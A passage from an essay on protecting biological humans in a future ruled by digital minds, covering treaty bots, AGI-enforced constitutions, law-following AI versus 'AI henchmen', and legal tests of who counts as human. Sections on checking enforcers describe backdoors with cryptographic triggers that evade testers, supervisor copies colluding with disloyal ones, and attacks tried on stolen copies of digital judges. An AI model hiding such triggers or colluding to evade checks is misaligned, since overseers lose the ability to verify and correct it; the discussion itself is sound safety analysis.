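Both arguments can be right, because growth would make the Earth less valuable relative to everything else and also easier to take. Those who are already rich may still take something of little relative value if the risk is low enough. The United States had settled most of a continent when prospectors found gold in the Black Hills of Dakota in 1874. The hills made up well under 1% of the country's land and belonged to the Lakota Sioux under a treaty that required three-quarters of their adult men to approve any sale. Congress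 took the hills in 1877 with signatures from only about a tenth of the men.

The Earth's resources would also matter more to some digital minds than to digital society as a whole. If each mind ran on a kilowatt, a fifth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth could power about 35 trillion of them. A poor faction might want that energy badly even if rich ones had no use for it. Digital minds would also start out on the Earth, so its land and power stations would be their main resources until they had built an economy in space. The reserve would be in greatest danger during those early years, when it still held a large share of all the resources in use.

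Some digital minds might also want to interfere for reasons unrelated to resources. They might fear that humans would build a weapon or a hostile AI, and demand to inspect every laboratory on the planet. Humans could reduce this fear by accepting inspections, but the majority would then see any defences the humans had.

One variant would leave humans the surface and send AI underground. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes that AI turn parts of the Earth's interior into computing hardware, run it on geothermal energy and pay humans for the land. Geothermal energy probably wouldn't satisfy a growing AI society for long, because heat flows out of the Earth at about 47 terawatts, only two or three times humanity's present energy use. If the machines brought in more power from elsewhere, their waste heat would rise through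 the humans' land.

### What a reserve would still need from outside

A border would not protect humans from every outside threat. Solar collectors closer to the sun could shade the Earth, and factories upwind could poison a smaller territory's air, so the guarantee would have to cover sunlight, air, water and climate as well as land. Territories on the Earth would also share diseases and communications networks with their neighbours.

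A territory governed by humans might still depend on digital minds for medicine, chips and the software that ran its power grid. In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied the two million people of West Berlin, along with much of their electricity. American and British aircraft supplied the city by air with about 2.3 million tons of goods, mostly coal and food. A human territory that depended on imports would need allies who could do the same. Otherwise, a digital government could end the territory's independence by stopping deliveries, perhaps under the pretext of a trade dispute.

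Humans could reduce the danger by growing their own food, stockpiling medicines and keeping older machinery that they could repair themselves, but this would make them poorer than they had to be. Every generation would be tempted to replace a poor local hospital with a far better foreign one, and each such choice would be sensible on its own.

Territory would also give humans somewhere to keep weapons. Nuclear missiles might deter digital minds whose hardware was on Earth, but would do little to deter minds with copies spread across the solar system. The missiles would give the digital majority a strong motive to strike first, perhaps before any human had noticed a threat.

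### Who could be the outside guarantor?

Austria defended South Tyrol partly because Austrians saw its people as their own. If every state had a digital majority, no foreign state would see the people of a human territory that way, except perhaps a state of uploads who still felt human. Human territories would have to hope that digital states defended them for other reasons.

If two digital states feared each other, each might fight to keep the other from seizing a useful human territory. Other countries cared about Åland partly because guns on the islands could threaten Stockholm and shipping in the northern Baltic. Humans might therefore be safest in a neutral, demilitarized territory that every rival wanted to keep from the others.

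The historical evidence on how well rivals keep such commitments is mixed. Britain and Spain armed and traded with Native American nations while competing with the United States. In the peace talks of 1814, Britain demanded a permanent Native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand when it threatened to prolong the war. After that, the Native nations had no rival power to use as leverage against the United States.

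Rivals can also agree to divide a territory. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but they divided all of Poland among themselves in three partitions between 1772 and 1795. Digital states that could bargain quickly and verify each other's promises might find it easier to partition a human territory than to guard it.

Even a guarantor that keeps its word may arrive too late. Britain had promised to protect Belgium's neutrality and went to war when Germany invaded in 1914, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years. In a war between fast digital minds, humans might die before help arrived.

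The balance between rivals also has to last. Suppose two digital states are the same size, and one grows by 20% a year because it has access to space while the other grows by 10%. The first will be ten times as large as the second in about 26 years, and the weaker state could no longer protect anyone. Bostrom and Shulman suggest adding to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the moon and other celestial bodies, to reduce the risk of conflict over resources there. An agreement that shared access to space among several digital states could help preserve the rivalry that humans would depend on.

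Humans could also spread their risk by holding territories in several digital states, with a right to move between them. If one state turned hostile, its human residents could find refuge in the others, as many Black southerners did in the North. This would not help if the same ideas or software turned all the states hostile at once.

A single power without rivals would have to both govern humans and guarantee their protection. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, one superintelligence divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, lets people move between them and enforces a universal ban on harming others. Humans are safe and mostly content. Those who want more say over their society keep quiet because they know challenging the machine would be suicidal.

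## Could machines be built to enforce the guarantee?

Every outside guarantor has been free to change its mind. Britain dropped its demand for a Native territory in 1814 when the demand got in the way of peace, and a digital state that protected humans could abandon them just as easily. Engineers might instead build digital minds that wanted above all to uphold the guarantee. Designing ordinary digital voters to want to keep the promise would make a breach less likely, but these enforcers would also have the job of stopping one. Humans would need a way to verify that the enforcers were loyal, and the enforcers would need enough force to stop nearly everyone else.

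### Treaty bots

Suppose two countries agree to keep their armies off an island, but neither trusts the other. They could build an intelligent machine, give it control of the island's defences and have it stop whoever lands. Bostrom and Shulman call such a machine a treaty bot, and they think that for many purposes it would have to be at least as intelligent as a human. That intelligence would let it enforce deals that no legal contract could capture, such as a promise of decent treatment, because it wouldn't need the fairly clear definition of a breach that a court does.

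Bostrom and Shulman suggest that societies could enforce constitutions by making exact copies of minds committed to protecting minority rights. A human police force has to find recruits in every generation and hope that they share its principles, but a copied force would not. However, the method works for any cause, including tyrannical rule, which Bostrom and Shulman also give as an example.

They describe two ways for parties that distrust each other to build a machine they can both trust. One is to build it together and make it transparent enough for both to understand. This fails if either side cannot detect a "Trojan horse", a hidden flaw or instruction that the other has slipped in. Reading the code carefully may not be enough to find one. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to hide a secret password in a login program whose written code looked clean. His method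 was to corrupt the compiler, the program that turns written code into instructions for the computer.

Alternatively, the less capable side could design the machine and the more capable side could inspect it. The designers would know what they had built, and the inspectors could probably find anything hidden inside. But this fails if the less capable side cannot design a machine good enough for the job.

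Humans would be the weaker side, probably by a wide margin. They could not be sure what was in an enforcer that digital engineers helped to build, but digital criminals might outwit one that humans built alone within hours of trying. As a compromise, digital engineers could build most of the machine while humans wrote a small, simple part that had to approve any use of force. But that part would rely on the rest of the machine for data on where humans were, so it would approve a missile strike on an occupied building if the camera data falsely showed the building was empty.

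Bostrom and Shulman think a group could more easily trust enforcement machines for internal use, because it could rely on its own engineers. Humans could use such machines to police a human territory, but a digital majority would have no reason to submit to them.

### How to preserve what a constitution means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues at much greater length that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution faithful to almost any set of values for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Shulman also co-wrote the proposal for treaty bots, so the two works are not independent sources.

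The first step is to store what the constitution's drafters meant. Writing preserves very little of this. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a moral problem that new technology raises. A society with the right technology could store whole minds instead. It might upload the drafters, or store an AI that had spent years questioning them about borderline cases.

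Engineers can then protect the stored mind from decay by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about three in a million. With five, it is about one in a hundred million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies would have to be far apart.

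When a new problem arose, officials would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. Because the answer might depend on how they described the problem, they could start several copies and give each the facts and arguments in a different order. They would have reason to worry if the copies disagreed, or if a copy that knew little about the case was appalled by what a better-informed copy had decided.

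The machines that did the daily work would have to keep learning, and this might gradually change what they valued. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a state that had passed thorough tests, and having copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. Testers could put the machines through simulated emergencies and examine their internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting the machines might wrong them if they can suffer.

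Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build as many loyal machines as it needed and stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival army or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space, though aliens might still defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues think it would have the resources for one loyal AI to watch each person constantly, but much less surveillance would probably be enough.

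### What this argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them. They are fairly sure that the institutions could store values and defeat rivals. They are less sure that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem), or that values would never drift. They are most confident that stability is feasible for a society that stays on Earth and is willing to give up progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible, but they say their arguments robustly support only a chance of at least 20%.

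A guarantee for humans would not need to last a million years to be useful. But Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. If those powers were already digital, humans would need the digital majority to consent to an institution designed to restrain it.

The philosopher William MacAskill has since used the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), citing institutions enforced by AGI as one reason to think that decisions made this century could shape the future permanently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he had already warned against fixing values too early, but he saw a paradox in that people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent anybody from locking in everything else. A short guarantee of human life and subsistence could be one such institution, since it would leave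 most other questions open.

### Officials who refuse illegal orders

Machine soldiers and police that refused illegal orders would be a more modest invention than a constitution that defended itself. They would matter most where humans still had the votes but digital minds held public office. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should serve their employers loyally but refuse to break important laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law.

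They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps the person they work for and they expect to get away with it. Henchmen resemble the "bad man" in an essay by Oliver Wendell Holmes, the judge who later ruled against Jackson Giles. The bad man cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it.

Human officials may have other reasons to obey the law, such as conscience or fear of prison or lawsuits. An aspiring dictator needs thousands of them to cooperate, and some may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would not.

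O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. If a human warden forged a note to stop the medicine, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI warden did it, the prisoner could not sue the machine, because US civil rights law allows such suits only against persons. If the state were also immune from suit, he might get nothing. Few participants at a 2025 workshop on the proposal disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human ones, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

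O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive jobs. Courts could cancel orders that came from henchmen, and chip makers might design chips that ran only certified agents. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral values as the standard for agents because elected legislatures make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Humans have another reason to prefer law, because a digital police officer who tried to do good might conclude that uploading everyone by force was good for them, whereas one who followed the law would refuse for as long as the law forbade it.

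But the same officer would stop refusing if a digital electorate changed the law. Digital officials who strictly followed South African law would have kept the Cape's Coloured voters on the common roll until the repeal of 1956, then removed them. A treaty bot could keep protecting the minority, but only by defying the lawful government, so persuading anyone to install one would be much harder.

Law-following agents also have to decide what an unclear law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting them use their own judgment, which might lead to eccentric conclusions, or having them predict what a court would decide, though many rules binding officials never come before a court. The history of voting in the American South suggests another problem with prediction. After 1903, an AI registrar in Alabama that relied on predicting court decisions would have concluded that no court would order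 it to register Giles. An AI that interpreted the Fifteenth Amendment for itself would probably have registered him. Digital officials who deferred to digital judges would likewise fail humans if those judges did.

Existing laws may also fail to cover harms that only machines can cause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a person takes it but damaging when AI systems take it at great speed or scale. For example, a million digital buyers might each lawfully buy a little water from a human town and together leave it with none.

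### How reliable would enforcers have to be?

AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but the agents may not obey. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that alignment techniques often failed in the leading models of the time. They saw no strong guarantee that more advanced agents would obey the law, even if trained to do so.

Designs in which copies supervise one another have a further weakness, because a flaw that made one copy disloyal could make its supervisors disloyal too. If the supervisors cooperate with the copies they supervise, they give no protection, however many there are.

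Later models may be much more reliable, but enforcers would need an extremely low failure rate. If they made 1,000 decisions a day about using force and got one in a million badly wrong, a disaster would still happen about every three years.

### Could humans check the enforcer?

Finnveden and colleagues expect that the testers will usually be at least as capable as the machine they test. Such testers would notice any clue the machine could use to recognize a test, and they would understand why a harmful action was harmful. Humans testing a much cleverer enforcer would have neither advantage.

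They suggest that many fast testers might together check a machine slightly more capable than any one of them. Humans could perhaps check one AI system, which would help check a slightly better one, and so on up to the enforcer. But a mistake at any step could let a disloyal machine through to later steps. If each of 20 steps had a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step worked would be only about 82%.

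A disloyal enforcer might also behave perfectly until it received a signal that no tester could produce. Finnveden and colleagues give an example that uses prime numbers. A computer can easily multiply two enormous primes, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. A saboteur who had chosen the primes could build an enforcer that changed sides when it received them, and testers could run simulations for centuries without finding the right numbers.

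Testers might do better by examining how the enforcer works internally. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI systems designed for inspection could probably become highly transparent if their makers were willing to make large sacrifices. But Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a back door in at least some kinds of model even from someone who can inspect the whole model.

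Bostrom and Shulman add that the public may not believe the few experts who can check a machine. They suggest chains of trust, in which each person relies on some authority that can verify an AI system, and people accept an answer when the systems trusted by their various authorities agree. Humans might use rival digital factions as authorities. If three factions each had an independent 80% chance of finding a back door, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But the factions would also have to report what they found. A faction would gladly expose a back door that served its rivals, but might keep quiet about one that let all digital minds escape the guarantee.

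### An army that answers to the constitution

If humans held 0.01% of all resources and spent everything on enforcers, the majority could still outspend them by almost 10,000 to one. The enforcers would therefore have to be the society's main army and police force. But a force strong enough to make the majority obey could also rule both the majority and the humans.

Machines built to enforce the guarantee might decide for themselves what threatens it, as Turkey's army did with the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. The army saw itself as the republic's guardian, and a 1961 law gave it the duty of protecting the republic. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and a new constitution followed each time. After the first coup, a special court tried the prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and he was hanged. The officers probably believed that they were saving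 the republic. A digital guardian might likewise treat a human protest against surveillance as a threat to the system that kept humans safe.

Engineers could build every armed machine to refuse to kill humans or help starve them. This would be less dangerous than building machines to overpower anyone who tried, and it would leave the majority without an army it could use against humans. But the protection would last only until someone built armed machines that did not refuse, so inspectors would have to watch the factories. It would also do little for humans if the majority merely stopped sending food.

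Either kind of enforcer would have to keep up with the society around it. If the enforcers stayed the same while other machines doubled in power every year, the other machines would be about a thousand times as powerful after ten years. Each upgrade to the enforcers could let their values drift or let its designers add a back door. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution could instead ban AI systems more advanced than its own. But such a ban might anger a digital majority far more than giving humans a tiny share of resources, and it could be the only reliable way to enforce the guarantee.

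### When the words run out

Suppose the guarantee forbids killing any human, and a healthy woman asks to be uploaded by a process that destroys her brain. An enforcer that thought this was killing would stop her. One that thought she would survive would let her go ahead, and might also see little wrong with uploading people who had not asked. The constitution's drafters might have disagreed about this themselves, in which case even storing their minds perfectly would not settle the question.

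Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution whose stored judges cannot agree could pick an option that is less than ideal but not catastrophic. Here, that would probably mean blocking the procedure. A healthy woman who could wait might accept this, but someone with a month to live would not.

Using exact copies of one enforcer would make it harder to corrupt by accident but easier to fool. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could experiment on copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the best attack on every copy. Lawyers get one chance to persuade a human judge, but a digital faction that stole a copy of a digital judge could try a million arguments on it in private, restarting it after each failure. An argument that worked on the stolen copy would probably work on the real judges too, unless they received the facts in a way the faction had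 not tested.

Precisely worded rules would leave less for enforcers to interpret, as they would for formalist judges. But such rules can become useless or harmful as circumstances change, and someone would then have to persuade the enforcers to accept new ones.

### Permanent mistakes

The US Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who escaped from slavery to another state. Many northerners refused to cooperate. In 1851, a Boston crowd freed Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia, from the courtroom where he was being held. He reached Canada, and prosecutors won no convictions for the rescue. Machines built to enforce the Constitution as its drafters understood it would have sent Minkins back. The drafters of a guarantee for humans would make mistakes too, and machines that enforced the guarantee perfectly would preserve those mistakes along with the rights.

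Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. Designing a mind never to question its purpose is a clear example of such a choice. They also suggest letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind veto changes to its values. Such a veto would help against sabotage, but the earlier version might share the original mistake.

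Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A simple democratic vote would not work here, because the enforcers would have to resist votes by the digital majority. They could accept only changes that humans and digital minds both approved in separate votes. That would let the two groups correct a mistake that harmed them both. But humans might refuse to correct a mistake that benefited them, and digital minds might persuade or bribe humans to give up something they needed.

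The guarantee could also begin with a fixed term. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start by making itself stable for a few decades and extend this later, as it learned what it wanted to preserve. Enforcers might serve for 50 years before both groups reconsidered their instructions. But the constitution would need a rule for what happened if the two groups disagreed. If the enforcers stood down, the majority would only have to wait for the term to end, as Zimbabwe's government did with the white seats. If they stayed on under their old instructions, either side could preserve a mistake for ever by refusing to agree to a change.

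The danger of error is therefore a reason to have machines enforce only the simplest protections. A rule against killing or starving humans who want to live will probably still seem right in a thousand years, but a rule that fixed how much land or energy each human should have might not. Humans would have to protect their interests in land and energy by means that people could still change.

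## Who would count as a biological human?

An enforcer that must never kill a human has to recognise one, as do the officials who deliver humans' food, count their votes and record who owns land in their territory. Today a birth certificate is enough to show that someone is human, because only humans get one. With uploads, brain implants and artificial bodies, drafters would have to define who counts as human. A digital majority could then get around the constitutional guarantee by changing or exploiting that definition, without changing any other wording.

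If the definition is too narrow, the majority can exclude people. For example, if it covered only people with unaltered genomes, a government could stop feeding everyone who had received gene therapy as a child and still claim to have fed every human. A definition that is too wide would let digital minds take over what humans have reserved for themselves. If there were a million ordinary humans, and anyone with a living human body could vote for the human chamber, digital minds could elect most of its members by growing 1.1 million bodies in laboratories and running them by remote control.

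### Five tests and six hard cases

Drafters could define a biological human by a human genome, by descent from humans, or by a brain made of living cells. They could instead define the class by its weaknesses, as minds that think slowly, die with their bodies and cannot be copied. Or they could register everyone alive on a chosen date and then close the register. All five tests would give the same result for nearly everyone alive today, but different results in cases that technology might produce.

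| Case | Human genome | Descent from humans | Organic brain | Vulnerability | Closed register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload whose body has died | No | Only if copying counts as descent | No | No | Only if registration outlives the body |
| Upload whose original still lives | No | Only if copying counts as descent | No | No | No, the original holds the place |
| Person with half the brain replaced | Yes | Yes | Depends on the threshold | Depends on whether the mind can now be copied | Yes |
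| Genetically enhanced person | Depends on how much change is allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they no longer age | Yes |
| Lab-grown human body run by a digital mind | Yes | The body perhaps, the mind no | No | No, if the mind can leave | No |
| Child of enhanced parents | Depends on how much change is allowed | Yes | Yes | Usually | No, if born after the date |

The genome test is easy to apply but can be cheated easily. In 1951, doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, and laboratories still grow them. The cells have human DNA, so a test based on DNA alone would give them a vote. The test would therefore have to require a whole living body, but a lab-grown body run by a digital mind would still pass. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) imagines an AI that moves between human bodies or occupies several at once. Under a genome test, that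 AI might get a vote for each body.

Blodgett-Ford also asks what percentage of human DNA a voter should need. People share about 99.9% of their DNA sequence with one another and nearly 99% with chimpanzees, so the threshold would have to fall within a narrow range. A family could also cross it gradually. If each generation replaced 5% of its remaining original genes with designed versions, less than half of the original genes would remain after 14 generations, though no child would differ much from its parents.

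A legal test based on vulnerability would come closest to the reason humans need protection, but people might lose their rights by becoming safer, for example by taking a cure for ageing. Digital minds could also make themselves vulnerable to qualify. One could run slowly on a single machine, lock its code against copying and claim a seat reserved for humans.

An upload whose body has died is the hardest to exclude on principle. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can amount to survival, much as a person survives a coma. If they are right, the upload is the same person who held human rights the day before. If the original is still alive, both the original and the upload have a claim to that past. If an original and all its copies shared one vote, the original could keep the place on the register while alive, and at most one upload could take it when the original dies. But if every registered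 human eventually uploaded, digital minds would lawfully come to hold all the human seats.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Requiring an organic brain becomes hard to apply once surgeons can replace part of one. The philosopher David Chalmers uses a thought experiment about such replacement to argue that silicon could support consciousness. A surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. The patient's behaviour never changes, because each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced.

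If the patient's consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished at one step or faded. It would be strange if consciousness depended on a single cell out of about 86 billion. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see faint pink while sincerely insisting, with no fault in their reasoning, that they saw bright red. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the experience never changed. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He thought a patient's experience might shrink away while the body carried on talking as if nothing had happened.

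The argument concerns consciousness, but it is also a problem for any legal threshold based on how many neurons have been replaced. If people lost their status once half their neurons had been replaced, they would lose their rights at the 43-billionth replacement without noticing any change in themselves. Any other fraction would be just as arbitrary.

Arbitrary lines are common in law. People don't become wiser on their eighteenth birthday, but countries need a voting age, and most people accept one because officials can check it and it is hard to cheat. Without a line for how much of a brain must be living tissue, a digital mind with a few living neurons attached could claim to be human. Bostrom and Shulman think that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of, but they accept that practical differences, such as how easily a mind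 can be copied, can justify different rules.

Drafters could count someone as a biological human if they would die when the living part of their brain died. Someone whose brain was half chips would usually still qualify. This test fits the reason for protecting humans, since a mind that depends on living tissue needs oxygen and food. Engineers would have to estimate whether the person would survive, and some cases would remain doubtful. Counting neurons would be a poor test, because it requires a brain scan and the count would not reflect implants that add abilities without removing any cells.

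The definition could also depend on how a person started out. A registered human who received an implant after a stroke would keep their status, however much of the brain surgeons later replaced, but a digital mind would not gain that status by adding living tissue. Under this rule, patients would not have to choose between treatment and rights, and no more digital minds could enter the class than the number of humans who had once been in it.

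### Descent, with a date attached

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem in defining peoples whose members marry outsiders. The Northern Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific, joined the United States on terms that let only people of "Northern Marianas descent" own land or hold long leases. The islands' constitution required at least one-quarter native blood, Chamorro or Carolinian, but also accepted the adopted children of people who qualified. Because ancestry can't be traced back indefinitely, it counted as full-blooded anyone who was born or living in the islands by 1950 and was a citizen of the territory that then included the islands.

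A rule that requires a minimum blood fraction can exclude a person's later descendants. If a full-blooded islander and all their descendants married outsiders, the great-grandchildren would have one-eighth islander blood and would not have the right to buy land. A rule that accepted anyone with a human ancestor would avoid this problem, but it might eventually cover beings with almost nothing human about them.

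The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the land rule in *Wabol v. Villacrusis* (1992). A company had taken a 30-year lease with an option for 20 more, which exceeded the 40-year limit. The court held that Congress could exempt the rule from the usual guarantee of equal treatment, writing that the Bill of Rights was not meant to be "a genocide pact for diverse native cultures", and it voided the lease.

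The islands also had to decide which companies counted as islanders. At first, islanders had to make up 51% of a company's directors and own 51% of its voting shares. In 1985, the islands raised both figures to 100%. A human territory would need a similar rule, or digital minds could buy its land through companies with cooperative human directors.

The same definition failed in court when the islands used it to restrict voting. In 1999, they amended their constitution so that only people of Northern Marianas descent could vote on changes to the land rule. A 2011 law required these voters to carry a card from an official registry. John Davis, a voter who lacked the required ancestry, sued. In *Davis v. Commonwealth Election Commission* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the definition was racial, despite its 1950 date and adoption rule, and that the voting limit therefore violated the Fifteenth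 Amendment.

Davis had already won in the trial court in 2014, so all voters could take part in that November's referendum on the definition. The voters, including people whom the definition excluded, loosened the ancestry requirement from "one quarter" to "some" and removed adopted children who had no native ancestry of their own. A digital electorate with the same opportunity could go further and vote itself into the class.

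The judges in *Davis* relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Hawaii had let only "Hawaiians" elect the trustees of an agency that ran programmes for them. State law defined Hawaiians as descendants of the people who lived in the islands in 1778, the year Captain Cook arrived. The Court ruled seven to two that Hawaii was using ancestry as a proxy for race, and it cited its earlier decision against grandfather clauses. It also pointed out that the voters and the main beneficiaries were different groups, because most of the money was for a smaller group with at least half Hawaiian ancestry.

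Guam tried a definition based on a legal event. It limited a planned vote on its relationship with the United States to people who had become US citizens under a 1950 law, and their descendants. The Ninth Circuit struck that down as well in *Davis v. Guam*. The ruling is a problem for a human register, because a list of everyone alive on a certain date becomes a rule about ancestry once it includes their children. If it excludes them, the protected class dies out within about a century.

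A definition unrelated to race might not help either. According to the Saipan Tribune's *9th Circuit Affirms Manglona's Ruling*, the trial judge in the Northern Marianas case thought the voting limit would have failed anyway, because it was not narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Drafters who wanted human-only votes would therefore have to write an explicit exception into the constitution's equality rules rather than leave judges to infer one.

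American courts allow recognised Native American tribes to limit their own elections to members. They treat tribal membership as political because tribes largely govern themselves. Humans might therefore do better to organise as a self-governing people with its own citizenship. But that reasoning covers only a people's internal affairs, whereas a human veto over national laws would affect everyone. *Race Over Rice* (2000) also criticises the Supreme Court for requiring Native Hawaiians to be either a political body or a racial group, and biological humans would fit neither category well.

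### Losing one's status

A government can also shrink a protected class by expelling members for how they live. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from a reserve in New Brunswick, Canada, lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 because she married a non-Indian man. Indian men who married non-Indians kept their status. When her marriage ended, she had no right to live on the reserve again.

In 1981, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Sandra Lovelace's right to share in her people's culture. According to ESCR-Net's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada, Communication No. 24/1977*, the Committee thought she still belonged because she had grown up on the reserve and left it only for the few years of her marriage. It found that no community elsewhere shared the group's language and culture, and that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the group's identity.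 The Mulroney Institute credits the ruling with a 1985 reform that let women in her position keep their status. Robinson, in *Have We Been Telling the Wrong Story About Lovelace v. Canada*, questions this popular account of how the reform came about.

An earlier Canadian law came closer to taking away people's status for enhancing themselves. Under the Indian Act of 1876, an Indian who earned a university degree or became a lawyer or clergyman automatically stopped being an Indian in law. The government presented this as a promotion to full citizenship, but it also removed from the group the people best able to argue with the government. A digital majority could do the same by offering implants that made humans intelligent enough to understand its laws, then declaring that anyone who accepted one no longer needed human rights.

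Malaysia makes legal status as a Malay depend partly on behaviour. Article 160 of the *Constitution of Malaysia* defines a Malay as someone who is Muslim, habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom. The person must also have a tie to Malaysia or Singapore dating from independence in 1957, or descend from someone who had one. Malays have a special position that includes quotas for government jobs and scholarships. An article on Mondaq, a legal information site, argues that the definition is not racial because it depends on religion, language and custom.

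A person who leaves Islam stops being Malay under this definition, but leaving can be difficult. Lina Joy, who grew up in a Malay Muslim family, became a Christian and asked the government to remove the word "Islam" from her identity card. In 2007, Malaysia's highest court ruled two to one that she first needed a certificate from the Islamic authorities. If the guarantee covered only those who lived in a traditional human way, digital minds could quickly learn the customs, and somebody would have to police what humans ate, how they gave birth and which medicines they took.

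The safest rule is that no one loses their status because of a treatment, enhancement or way of life. People might still want to renounce it, for example to take a job reserved for digital citizens. The constitution could let them give up their human vote and reclaim it after a waiting period, but bar them from giving up their right to food. Otherwise the digital majority could get people to give up that right by making them an offer when they were desperate.

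### Who keeps the register?

Any group that controls its own membership can treat some of its people unfairly. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 pueblo rule barred her children from membership but admitted the children of male members who married outsiders. Her children grew up in the pueblo and spoke its language, but they could not vote there or inherit her home. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the pueblo, partly because deciding membership is central to a people's existence.

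Humans would also have selfish reasons to exclude each other. If the guarantee gave them a fixed share of society's income, everyone who remained would gain a little each time someone left. Voters might expel enhanced people out of dislike and keep the money. In 2007, Cherokee voters amended their constitution to remove about 2,800 descendants of people the Cherokee had enslaved, despite an 1866 treaty that promised them membership. A federal court upheld the treaty in 2017, and the descendants regained their rights.

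Leaving the decision to the majority is more dangerous. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 classified the whole population by race, and a person's classification determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials had to judge whether someone looked white and whether other people generally accepted them as white. In 1966, they reclassified ten-year-old Sandra Laing as Coloured because of her skin and hair, although both her parents were officially white, and police took her out of her school. The following year, Parliament made descent more important than appearance, and officials changed her classification back to white.

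Laing's status depended on which officials looked at her and on the test that Parliament gave them, though she was the same girl throughout. Digital officials could have far better instruments, such as brain scans, but a government could still change the criteria for who counts as a biological human.

A register of biological humans could also help persecutors find them. Before the Second World War, Dutch local governments recorded residents' religion for routine administration. The German occupiers used these records to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews died. Cryptographic cards could reduce this danger by proving that their holders were on the register without revealing which entries were theirs. But someone would still have to keep the underlying records to replace lost cards.

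The register would be hardest to protect if anyone could apply to join it, because even an accurate test could admit more digital minds than humans if far more digital minds applied. Suppose a million humans and 100 million digital minds in lab-grown bodies take a test of humanity that is 99% accurate. The test will admit 990,000 of the humans and a million of the digital minds, giving the digital minds a narrow majority on the human register.

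Registering the first generation while digital minds were still few would avoid most of this problem. After that, people would join the register by birth, with two registered humans as witnesses. Parents who used artificial wombs would need another way to prove that their baby was not an empty body meant for a digital mind. Checking the baby's brain for hardware might be enough, though digital minds might later learn to run on living neurons.

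Humans should probably run the register, with an independent court able to add people they wrongly left out. The court should not be able to add a new category of member, or to remove anyone without proof of fraud. Mistakes would be less dangerous if the court had three human and three digital judges, and a tie left the person on the register. As on any mixed panel, registered humans would have to choose the human judges.

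### Enhanced voters

Keeping enhanced people in the class would not settle how they should vote. Blodgett-Ford distinguishes moderate enhancements from extreme ones, which make others doubt that the person is human. Possible extreme cases include a human brain in a robot body or a brain grown from human neurons in a laboratory. Because American officials kept Black and Native American people from voting for so long, Blodgett-Ford expects people with extreme enhancements to lose the right to vote where they are a minority.

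The same could happen to people without enhancements once enhancement became normal. Blodgett-Ford suggests that governments might move voting to brain implants, or write ballots so long and difficult that only enhanced people could read them. A human chamber could thus exclude ordinary humans even if no digital minds took part. If 70% of registered humans had implants and no longer ate farmed food, they might trade away the farmland that the other 30% needed.

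Linked minds raise a different problem. Blodgett-Ford imagines several people whose brains share one consciousness, and asks whether they should have no vote, one vote, or one each. One vote per registered person would be easy to count, and people could join such a group without losing their vote. But a group could also recruit members to vote as a bloc, and any digital minds in the group might control how its registered members voted.

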